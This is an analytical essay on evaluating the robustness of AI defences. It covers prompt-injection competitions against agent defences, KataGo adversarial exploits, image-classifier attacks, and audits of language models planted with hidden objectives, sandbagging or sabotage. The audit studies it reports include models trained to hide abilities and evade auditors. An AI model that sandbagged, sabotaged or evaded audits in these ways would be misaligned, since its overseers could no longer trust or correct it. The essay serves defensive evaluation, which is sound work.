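The comparison between people and the search is uneven, because more than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes, while the search ran only once per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the search did better than the other two. A single expert who found no attack could also easily have been wrong to conclude that the system was robust.

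People's individual attempts rarely succeeded either. Only 1% to 2% of submissions worked against OpenAI's GPT-5 with MELON, depending on the model's reasoning setting. At that rate, a small team making 30 attempts would have had a good chance of finding no successful attack.

### KataGo

Perhaps these defences failed because the models behind them weren't very capable. Researchers can check this in Go, where computers play far better than people do and an attacker is limited to legal moves. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program.

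KataGo chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, and its search budget is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. The version from December 2023 is superhuman at about 64 visits. In 2023, Tony Wang and others trained an attacker that won 97% of games against an earlier version using 4,096 visits. Amateurs can beat the attacker, but it gets KataGo to misjudge a ring-shaped group of stones and lose the whole group. Even with ten million visits per move, KataGo lost 72% of the games.

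Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against frozen copies of each defended program. An attacker could query the program's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. All the attackers below used 600 visits per move.

| Defence | New attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known exploits, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
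| | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on known exploits, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Final attacker from the same process | 4,096 | 59% |
| | Final attacker from the same process | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Atari | 512 | 81% |
| | Atari | 4,096 | 4% |
| | Stall | 512 | 91% |
| A vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

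**Training on known exploits.** From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions that showed the ring weakness. The retrained program stopped losing to the original attacker, but new attackers beat it with rings of other shapes. Another, called the gift attacker, exploited an unrelated weakness in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally recapture. This attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, though it did worse when KataGo searched more deeply. Its training used only 6% as much compute as KataGo's.

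Tseng and colleagues then tried iterated adversarial training, alternating between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. Each new defender learned to beat the latest attacker. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games to any attacker it had trained against, but it lost 59% to the next attacker from the same process. Two attackers trained outside the process, called atari and stall, won 81% and 91% of their games against it at 512 visits.

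The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did fairly badly against their defenders, but the final attacker beat all of those defenders. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck, although their poor results had looked like progress in defence. The atari attacker also got stuck, winning 4% of games at 4,096 visits. An evaluator who had tried only that attacker at that setting would have missed the one that won 59%.

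KataGo's developer had suggested that the ring weakness came from convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built with a vision transformer instead, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at about the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, but a retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536.

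### Exploitability

Game theory has a name for what all these attackers were trying to measure. A player's exploitability is how much the best possible opponent could gain against it, compared with what that opponent would get against perfect play. In Go, if players take turns with each colour and a draw counts as half a win, it comes to:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\sigma}W(\sigma,\pi)-\tfrac{1}{2}$$

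Here π is the defender, σ is any opponent, and W is the opponent's win rate. A perfect player has zero exploitability, because no opponent beats it more than half the time.

A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, just as an attack on a classifier gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The gift attacker's 91% win rate shows that KataGo's exploitability at 512 visits was at least 41 percentage points. The atari attacker's 4% win rate gives no information about exploitability, because a copy of the defender would have won half the games.

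Exploitability also doesn't distinguish being tricked from being outplayed. At 4,096 visits, the undefended KataGo beat the defender from the nine-round process in 66% of games by ordinary strong play, compared with 59% for the final attacker, so a loss of skill offset part of the defence's gain in robustness. Tseng and colleagues therefore also ask whether a person of ordinary ability could take over at the critical moment and avoid the loss. For the attacks they studied, even an amateur usually could, and none of the defended programs passed this test.

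### Defences that lasted

The main exception to this record is adversarial training for image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences and found no attack that reduced the claimed robustness of the two that used adversarial training, one of which was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues.

A larger test followed in 2020, when Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and one uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. The variety matters, since one classifier kept 89.48% accuracy under one version of PGD and 0% under the other.

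Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them. Thirteen lost more than 10 percentage points, and eight of those lost more than 30, but the median loss was about four points. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network on CIFAR-10 fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that grew out of this work, still listed that network at 44.04% in April 2026, eight years after its publication at ICLR. The leading model reached 73.71%, using 300 million synthetic training images. Most of the models near the top also use adversarial training, so this line of research has made real progress. But changes too small to matter to a person still fool the leading model on more than a quarter of images, and Salvatore and colleagues describe current networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision.

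Two of the models AutoAttack has tested come with proofs that give a lower bound on true robust accuracy, which limits how much the attack could have missed. One model has a proven accuracy of 93.32% and a measured accuracy of 93.96%, so AutoAttack missed at most 0.64 percentage points. For the other, the figures are 32.24% and 32.64%, so it missed at most 0.40 points. This is good evidence that AutoAttack has high detection power, although both models were trained to make proofs easy, which may also have made them easier to attack.

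RobustBench also lists each model's lowest accuracy under any known attack. For most models this is the AutoAttack figure, which could mean that better attacks failed or that nobody tried one. The leaderboard's organisers invite adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack warns that its own result may be too high. They also restrict which kinds of model they accept, because AutoAttack is less reliable on some. The small losses on the leaderboard are therefore weak evidence about unusual defences.

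### Which defences get attacked again?

Defences that someone has attacked again aren't a random sample of all defences. RobustBench reports more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, but the surveys here cover fewer than a hundred models. The surveys also differ in how their targets were chosen.

| Survey | How it chose defences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | The first seven papers on detection | All 10 methods evaded |
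| *Obfuscated Gradients* | ICLR 2018 defences that claimed full-access robustness without proof | 7 of 9 fell, one of them partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Defences from leading conferences, picked to show different ideas | All 13 broken |
| Croce and Hein | Recent models that were available or that they could retrain | 13 of 49 lost more than 10 points |
| Nasr and colleagues | Well-known language-model defences, picked to cover different techniques | All 12 broken or badly weakened |

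A team that attacks a defence and fails has little to publish, and this alone can distort the published record. Suppose developers publish 100 defences, of which 40 would hold up. Attackers pick 30 at random, break 18, fail to break the other 12, and publish only the successes. Readers would see 18 attacked defences, all broken, although 40% of all the defences are sound.

The surveys from 2017 and 2018 largely avoid this problem because their defences were selected by a simple rule. Tramèr and colleagues chose their targets by judgement, but they report results for every defence they originally selected. They left out defences that they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. Their thirteen defences therefore cover different ideas well but are not representative of published models, many of which are small changes to adversarial training.

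More importantly, Nasr and colleagues excluded "plan-then-execute" defences, in which an agent decides what actions to take before it reads any untrusted text. An injected instruction can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack would fail in most of their scenarios. These defences suit only some tasks and make agents less useful, but including them would have changed the finding that all twelve defences fell.

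Other kinds of selection make defences look better than they are. Several developers never replied to Croce and Hein or couldn't supply a model or code, and defences that nobody can rerun are probably weaker than average. Most defences have also never faced an outside attacker, so if one has gone unbroken for years, that may only mean nobody was interested in attacking it.

The attackers aren't typical either. Nicholas Carlini is an author of every survey except Croce and Hein's, and most evaluators have less experience of breaking defences than he does. The record is therefore better evidence of what expert attackers can do to a defence than of how often an ordinary evaluation would expose the weakness.

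### What prior does the record support?

For these estimates, a defence "holds up" if its reported robustness stays about the same under a competent independent attack. It doesn't have to withstand every possible attack, and no network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard does.

The 2017 and 2018 surveys are the best guide to whether a new defence will hold up, because their choice of targets was the most constrained. Together they cover 19 methods, of which two held up. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability from a small count by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives 3 in 21, or 14%. Both survivors used adversarial training. Without them, the count is 0 of 17 and the estimate falls to 1 in 19, or about 5%.

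These figures are imprecise. The 17 failures had causes in common, so they provide less evidence than 17 independent trials would. The true figure could be higher because of publication bias, but the 25 further failures reported in 2020 and 2025 suggest a lower one. A prior of 5% to 10% seems reasonable for a defence built on a new idea, and the 10% used in the earlier odds calculation is at the generous end of that range.

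Almost all of these defences had survived their developers' own attacks, so the 5% to 10% estimate already accounts for that. An evaluator who raises the estimate because a defence's paper reports failed attacks is counting the same evidence twice. Only a new search should change it. If an independent attack with 90% detection power found nothing, an estimate of 5% would rise to about 34%.

A variant of a defence that has lasted deserves a higher prior, but how much higher depends on what the developers changed. Croce and Hein tested seven CIFAR-10 models that kept the basic approach of Mądry and colleagues, which is to train on images altered to raise the loss. Their developers had added data, started from a pretrained network, stopped training early or reduced the computation needed for the training attack. These models lost 0.3 to 4.7 points. Five other models were also trained on altered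 images, but their developers chose the alterations by a different rule. Those models lost 23 to 40 points, and all five ended up less robust than the network of Mądry and colleagues.

For a variant of the first kind, it seems fair to start with about 90% confidence that the reported figure is right to within five points. But the same record gives little support to claims of small improvements. If a new method reports a gain of two points over the method it modifies, and re-evaluation typically lowers scores by four, the gain could easily be an error in the original test.

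Components added to a finished model need particular care. RobustBench lists three cases where developers added one to a robust network and someone later found an attack stronger than AutoAttack:

| Addition | Original network, best known attack | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
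| MeanSparse, on another model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| A neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In each case the addition appeared to help under AutoAttack, but the new model did slightly worse than the original under the stronger attack. Most of the robustness came from the original network and survived. When a paper proposes such an addition, it is sensible to expect that the inherited robustness will probably hold up and that the claimed gain probably won't.

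The 90% figure cannot be assumed to hold in other fields. Iterated adversarial training in Go follows the same principle as PGD training, yet the final defender still lost most of its games to the next attacker. One likely reason is that attacks are harder to find in Go. PGD quickly finds changes that are close to the worst allowed, so an image classifier trains against nearly the strongest attacks. In Go, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, and the defender trained against only a few kinds.

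Language models seem closer to Go in this respect, since even a well-funded automated search missed nine breakable scenarios out of 29. Defenders trained together with an attacker, like those from Microsoft and OpenAI, are too new to have a record. Until outsiders have attacked more of them, the prior for them should stay much closer to the prior for a new idea than to the 90% for PGD variants.

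## How can the attacker itself be tested?

An evaluator can measure the detection power of a particular search by running the same search on a target known to be weak. The record of past defences helps estimate the prior odds that a verifier is robust, but not the search's detection power.

One way to test the attacker is to plant a weakness in the verifier and check that the attacker finds it. The planted weakness serves as a positive control, which medical laboratories use routinely. A technician who tests blood for a virus also tests a sample known to contain it. If that sample comes back negative, the test isn't working, and the laboratory can't trust its other negative results.

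### The binarization test

An undefended image classifier would be a poor control, because an attack may work well on it and still fail against the masked gradients of a defence. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore keep nearly all of the defended network. They leave its feature extractor alone, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and replace only the last layer, the readout, which turns those numbers into an answer. For each test image, the evaluator does the following:

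1. Draw random variations of the image that stay inside the limit on allowed changes (usually 999 of them).
2. Draw one more variation that lies exactly at the limit.
3. Run all of these images through the defence's own feature extractor.
4. Train a new readout with two classes. The original image and the 999 variations belong to one class, and the variation at the limit belongs to the other. If no readout separates them perfectly, skip this image.
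5. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the new two-class classifier.
6. Run a random search with a similar number of tries.

The variation at the limit is an allowed change that moves the image into the other class, so an error certainly exists, and any failure to find one is due to the attack. The attack's score is the share of test images on which it finds an error.

The random search shows whether the test was hard enough. If the attack scores 97% and random guessing scores 95%, almost any attack would have passed. An evaluator can make the test harder by moving the dividing line between the classes closer to the planted error, which leaves fewer images on the wrong side. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack scores almost 100%. An attack that never reaches that score has failed, and one that does should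 also score well above random search.

Three attacks on one defence had cut its robust accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test got harder, the two weaker attacks scored lower, while the strongest stayed at 100%. In this case, at least, the test separated strong attacks from weak ones.

### Eleven failures out of thirteen

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test on the original evaluations of 13 published defences, with a pass mark of 95%. Eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the corresponding defences, so those nine failures were correct warnings, although they came too late to be useful. Nobody had yet broken the other two.

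One of the two defences had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it found the planted error on only 4% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the code and found that some of the network's internal settings kept changing while the attack ran. They froze those settings and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 100% on the test and cut the defence's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

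Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the developers had set it to change the classifier's own answer rather than to move it away from the correct label. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't expose this mistake because its two-class classifier is always right about the original image. In the other evaluation, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the team couldn't make the test harder.

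Four of the improved attacks that later broke these defences also failed the test. Their successes still show that the defences can be broken, but their failures on the remaining images are weak evidence of robustness, and a stronger attack may exist.

Defences with a detector need an extra test, because the attacker has to fool the classifier without setting off the detector. In the regular version, the evaluator plants an error that the detector accepts. But a detector built for the original task may reject almost nothing in the new one, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted version, in which the evaluator plants an error that the detector flags and the attack has to find a flagged error. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both versions.

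The other unbroken defence included a detector, which its developers' attack ignored. That attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack that also targeted the detector scored 99% and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

### Warning signs in the attack's own run

A cheaper approach is to look for signs of trouble while the attack is running. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, define six:

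| Indicator | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average |
| Silent success | The attack found an error along the way but returned a different image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving noticeably over the last ten steps |
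| Transfer failure | The attack fools a simplified stand-in but not the defence itself |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change |

Silent success came from a bug in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries.

The last indicator serves as a positive control without anyone having to plant an error. An attacker with no limit on its changes could swap the picture for one of a different class, so an error always exists. A related check is to raise the limit gradually. A perfect attacker's success rate never falls as the limit grows, but FGSM's fell on the collapsed network that Teymourian and colleagues attacked. Both checks are easy to pass, however, and an attack that succeeds with unlimited changes may still miss most of the errors within a limit of 8/255.

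Pintor and colleagues re-examined seven defences, and every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator. After they repaired the attacks, robust accuracy, originally between 32% and 95%, fell to 9% or less. Two sound evaluations triggered no indicators. They then used part of AutoAttack on six models reputed to be robust. For each model, the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of the ten images they tried. They call these evaluations unreliable, but didn't go on to find a lower robust accuracy. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still search well close to it.

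If no indicator is triggered, the evaluator has ruled out six known problems. As Pintor and colleagues point out, a stronger attack might still succeed, just as software that passes its tests may still have bugs. The indicators also apply only to attacks that use gradients, whereas the binarization test works with any attack and gives a success rate.

### Do mislabelled images measure robustness?

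*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* plants its weaknesses earlier, in the training data. In the main experiment, the researchers picked 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 that seemed to lie close to the boundary between two classes. They turned these images into canaries by giving each one the label of its second most likely class, so a picture of a cat might be labelled "dog". They then trained a network with PGD adversarial training.

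After training, the network gave the false label to 337 of the 500. The researchers then attacked those 337 by searching for an allowed change that would restore the true label, and found one for 307 (91.10%). An ordinary attack on correctly classified test images succeeded only 36.82% of the time. The paper presents the gap as evidence of failures that standard scores do not show.

The two figures measure different things, though. An ordinary attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, while recovering a canary turns a wrong answer into the right one. The canary image still shows a cat, and nearly all the other cats in the training data are labeled correctly, so a network that has learned what cats look like might need only a small change to the image to classify it correctly. Easy recovery could therefore be a sign that the network has learned the class well. The canaries also came from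 near a boundary, where small changes matter most, while the test images were ordinary ones.

A control experiment in the paper's appendix supports this reading. The researchers matched each canary with a training image of the same class that seemed about equally close to a boundary, but didn't relabel that image. The network misclassified 23.80% of these images as the second most likely class. The attack restored the true label for 99.16% of those, with smaller changes than the canaries needed. So relabelling made the wrong answer more common but didn't make images easier to recover. A fairer comparison would attack correctly classified images from near the boundary, pushing them away from the true label.

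Comparing defences by this measure is also risky. TRADES had a recovery rate of only 64.29%, which makes it look much more robust than plain PGD training. But the TRADES network had adopted the false label for 490 canaries, compared with 337 for the PGD network, and the attack recovered 315 of them, slightly more than the 307 it recovered from the PGD network. In separate runs, the researchers showed the network each canary ten times instead of once. The share of canaries for which it adopted the false label rose from 25.0% to 60.2%, while the share of those that the attack could recover fell from 65.60% to 35.88%.

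Another weakness of this audit as a positive control is that the attack may fail to recover a canary because no allowed change would recover it. In the binarization test, an error always exists, so a miss is a failure of the attack. The audit is therefore more useful for finding where a network is fragile than for measuring an attacker's power.

### Bugs planted in software

Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. Nobody knows how many bugs an ordinary program contains, so a tester can't count the ones a fuzzer missed. LAVA, a tool for testing fuzzers, solves this by automatically inserting artificial bugs. The Magma benchmark instead puts back real bugs that developers had fixed. It also records whether a fuzzer reached the faulty code without triggering the bug, which helps explain why the fuzzer missed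 it.

Testing a fuzzer on artificial bugs can make it look more effective than it is. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) compared artificial bugs with naturally occurring ones by running eight fuzzers on 16 programs, using more than 733,000 hours of processor time. The artificial bugs were easier to find, as measured by median time to discovery, but they were still useful for comparing the strengths and weaknesses of different fuzzers.

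When testers use planted bugs to estimate how many natural ones remain, the estimate depends on whether the fuzzer finds both kinds at the same rate. Suppose a fuzzer finds 18 of 20 planted bugs and nine natural ones. If it also finds 90% of natural bugs, the program had about ten, and about one is left. If it finds only 45% of them, the program had about 20, and about 11 are left.

The mix of planted flaws also matters. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a project in which AI agents build checkers for the output of automated solvers, planted 61 defects of six kinds to test its automatic checks, which stopped 47 of them (77%). But 39 of the 61 were of a single kind that the checks always caught, while all seven defects of another kind, tests that tested nothing, got through. With a different mix, the same checks could have scored far higher or lower. After the developers fixed the checks,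 none of the planted defects got through. New defects would be a better test of the fixed checks, since the developers already knew about the original ones.

### Auditors and models with hidden flaws

Researchers now plant flaws in AI models to test the people and programs that audit them. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a language model without knowing what hidden objective its training had given it, and three found the objective. An automated agent described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found seven of ten planted behaviours.

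*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secretly favouring one country's interests, and has been trained not to admit it. An automated investigator questions the model, then makes ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best extra tool.

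The investigators' success rate depended heavily on how developers planted a behaviour in a model. Averaged over all the tools, investigators succeeded on 51.3% of the models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They succeeded on 22.2% of the models that learned the same behaviours from example conversations and had the stronger training. A benchmark with only the first kind of model would have shown a success rate more than twice as high as a benchmark with only the second.

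All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a clean model. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) included clean models. Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk factor that lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, seeing only the model's predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on the flawed copies (96%).

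The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample was 24 models. The auditor found the flaw in 23 of them (96%, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%). The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors. It also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, though many of these reports described something real but minor. Someone therefore has to check such an auditor's findings before deciding that a model is clean. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the 96% may not apply to a flaw of an unexpected kind.

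Flaws that someone has tried to hide are harder to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could spot sandbagging, in which a model hides its true abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the three clean ones odd habits to mislead the auditors. The auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three clean ones. When they could also train the models, they still classified only two of the five correctly. Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, but a report from these auditors that a model was clean would have been weak evidence that it was.

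Anthropic got a better result when it tested its own pre-release audit on easier targets. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work without teaching them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one saboteur. It had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost that evidence when it summarised about 2,100 conversations in one report. The test therefore identified a step in the audit that Anthropic can fix.

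Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that theirs are easier to find, because narrow training can leave visible traces. Taylor and colleagues think theirs may be harder to find than accidental sandbagging, partly because their models learned to underperform without reasoning about it in writing, where a monitor could read it.

### What does finding 18 of 20 planted flaws show?

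If an attacker finds only two of 20 planted flaws, its power against such flaws is around 10%. If it then finds nothing in the real verifier, a 10% prior probability that the verifier is robust rises to only 11%. The verifier may still be robust, but the failed search is almost no evidence of it.

Suppose the attacker finds 18 of 20 flaws instead. Its measured power is 90%, so failing to find an attack on the verifier would raise the probability of robustness from 10% to 53%. But 20 flaws are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the attacker's power runs from about 70% to 97%. The probability of robustness would be 27% at the low end and 80% at the high end.

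A larger sample would narrow that range, but it wouldn't show whether natural flaws resemble the planted ones. Let s be the chance that, if the verifier is fragile, the attacker is facing a weakness like the planted ones. The search's power is then:

$$d = s\,d_{\text{like}} + (1-s)\,d_{\text{unlike}}$$

The positive control measures only d_like, the power against weaknesses of the planted kind. Suppose that is 90%, and that the attacker finds other kinds 10% of the time:

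| Chance that the weakness is like the planted ones | Detection power | Probability of robustness after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 53% |
| 60% | 58% | 21% |
| 20% | 26% | 13% |

The attacker passes the same control in every row. An evaluator who reports 90% power is assuming that the first row holds, and the control gives no evidence that it does.

Evaluators can make the assumption more reasonable by planting real flaws that earlier attacks missed rather than invented ones. Someone other than the attacker's developers should plant the flaws, and should hold some back until the developers have finished tuning the attack. Reporting results separately for each kind of flaw also helps, because an attacker that finds 90% of flaws overall could still miss every flaw of one kind.

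## How many failed attempts are enough to bound the risk?

Many evaluators have no positive control, only a count, such as 3,000 attempts to get something past a filter and no successes. Under strict assumptions, this count gives an upper bound on how often the filter fails. Below, a failure is a mistake by the verifier, and a clean trial is one it handled correctly.

### The rule of three

Suppose a verifier gets each trial wrong with the same probability p, and no trial affects another. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The ceiling is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

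$$(1-p)^n=0.05\;\Rightarrow\;n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\;\Rightarrow\;p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p, using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A filter that fails at that rate would still make about 1,000 mistakes in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

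The 95% means that evaluators who always set their ceilings this way will set them too low at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular filter's risk is below its ceiling, which can't be calculated without a prior.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, list two further assumptions behind such a bound. The oracle must never make a mistake, and each input must be as likely to appear in testing as in real use.

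### Failure rates too low to test

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. They started from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely before testing. For separate trials, the chance that the next m are clean after n clean ones is:

$$\frac{\int_0^1(1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1(1-p)^{n}\,dp}=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

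After n clean trials, the chance that the next m will all be clean is almost exactly one half when m equals n. For example, after 3,000 clean trials, there is an even chance that the next 3,000 will all be clean, a 9% chance for the next 30,000, and a 0.3% chance for the next million.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that a uniform prior is unrealistic, because people usually know something about a system before they test it. But a better prior doesn't solve the problem. They consider an engineer who wants to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours of testing, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the engineer has to believe before the test that the chance is already 46%, so the test adds only four percentage points.

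The same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take. They considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which implies one failure every ten billion hours on average. An engineer testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years.

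Engineers had hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are unrelated, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli objected that testing cannot establish that the failures are unrelated. In the best-known experiment, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the failures were unrelated. The same objection applies to stacked safety filters. Two filters that each miss one attack in 1,000 will both miss one in a million only if their misses are unrelated, and an attack that gets past one filter may well get past another trained on similar data.

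Testing can support more modest requirements. Bishop and colleagues describe the shutdown software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands (situations in which the software must shut the reactor down). A review then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor had a simpler backup system, and later testing supported that figure. Likewise, a developer who can't show that a verifier is extremely reliable may be able to add other protections that make lower reliability acceptable.

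### Testing again after a failure

In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) examined what to do when a test of a reactor's protection software finds a failure. The software had to handle 4,603 demands without failing, which would give 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The obvious policy is to fix any fault that appears and run the same test again.

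But under this policy even a bad system will eventually pass. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing each test. If the repairs don't improve it, it has a 63% chance of passing at least one of 100 tests. Developers follow the same policy when they keep patching a defence and attacking it again until one attack fails.

Littlewood and Wright instead count every demand since testing began, and they require more demands as failures accumulate. They give two versions of the rule, both starting from a uniform prior. One ends testing when there is a 99% probability that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and the other when there is a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will pass without a failure.

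| Failures so far | Total demands needed, failure-rate rule | Total demands needed, prediction rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the failure-rate rule, a system that fails on its 1,000th demand needs another 5,635 demands without a failure. If it fails on the last demand of the first test, it needs only 2,033 more, so the second test is shorter than the first. The prediction rule would require 4,627 more in that case. Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction rule because a failure always makes the next test longer. They also note that a 99% bound leaves a 1% chance of a higher failure rate and does not show how much higher.

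Both rules ignore any improvement from a repair. They also ignore the chance that a repair creates a new fault, which is a more serious omission for a trained model. Retraining a model on one kind of attack can change its answers to unrelated inputs, so the earlier clean trials may not apply to the retrained model.

### Assuming the worst about what nobody knows

A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few experts can supply one. Bishop and colleagues ask the expert for a single belief, such as 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, then assumes the worst about everything the expert didn't specify.

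They developed it to examine an informal argument they had heard from safety assessors, that if we are 99% confident a system's chance of failure per demand is no more than one in 100,000, we can treat one in 1,000 as certain. That confidence alone doesn't justify the conclusion, because there might be a 1% chance that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand would then be about 1%, which is ten times one in 1,000.

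Clean trials greatly reduce the worst-case risk because they rule out the worst filters. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a filter fails at most once in 10,000 trials. Before any testing, the worst case is that the filter always fails if the evaluator is wrong, which gives a 10% chance of failure on the next trial. After 3,000 clean trials, a filter that always fails is ruled out, and the worst-case chance of failure on the next trial falls to about 0.011%. If the evaluator had started out only 10% sure, it would fall to about 0.047%.

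These figures still assume that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, dropped this assumption. They used a model with two parameters, the failure rate x and the probability λ that one failure is immediately followed by another. The chance of n clean trials is then:

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

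If λ equals x, a failure makes the next one no more likely, and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. A larger λ means that failures come in clusters with long clean stretches between them. For a system that fails once in 1,000 demands, the formula gives these chances of passing the reactor test of 4,603 demands:

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent trials) | 1% |
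| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 100% | 99.9% |

In the last row, the whole test provides only as much evidence as a single trial. Even a small suspicion that trials are perfectly correlated limits what testing can achieve. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a verifier has both a 10% failure rate and perfectly correlated trials. Such a verifier has a 90% chance of producing a clean result on a test of any length, so clean results can't lower the evaluator's 5% estimate below about 4.5%. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

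### Attackers don't sample at random

Attacks on a verifier are usually correlated, so they can't all count as separate trials. For 3,000 attempts, the rule of three would put the ceiling at 0.1%, but if the attempts amount to ten different ideas, a ceiling based on ten trials is about 26%. (The approximation 3/n is a little too high for such small numbers.)

Attackers also choose their inputs. Suppose a malware scanner misreads a file format that appears in one of every ten million ordinary files. If the scanner makes no errors on 3,000 random ordinary files, the test correctly shows that it rarely fails in ordinary use. But an attacker who discovers the format can use it every time and always succeed. Testing any number of random files wouldn't bound the attacker's success rate, because the attacker's files come from a different distribution.

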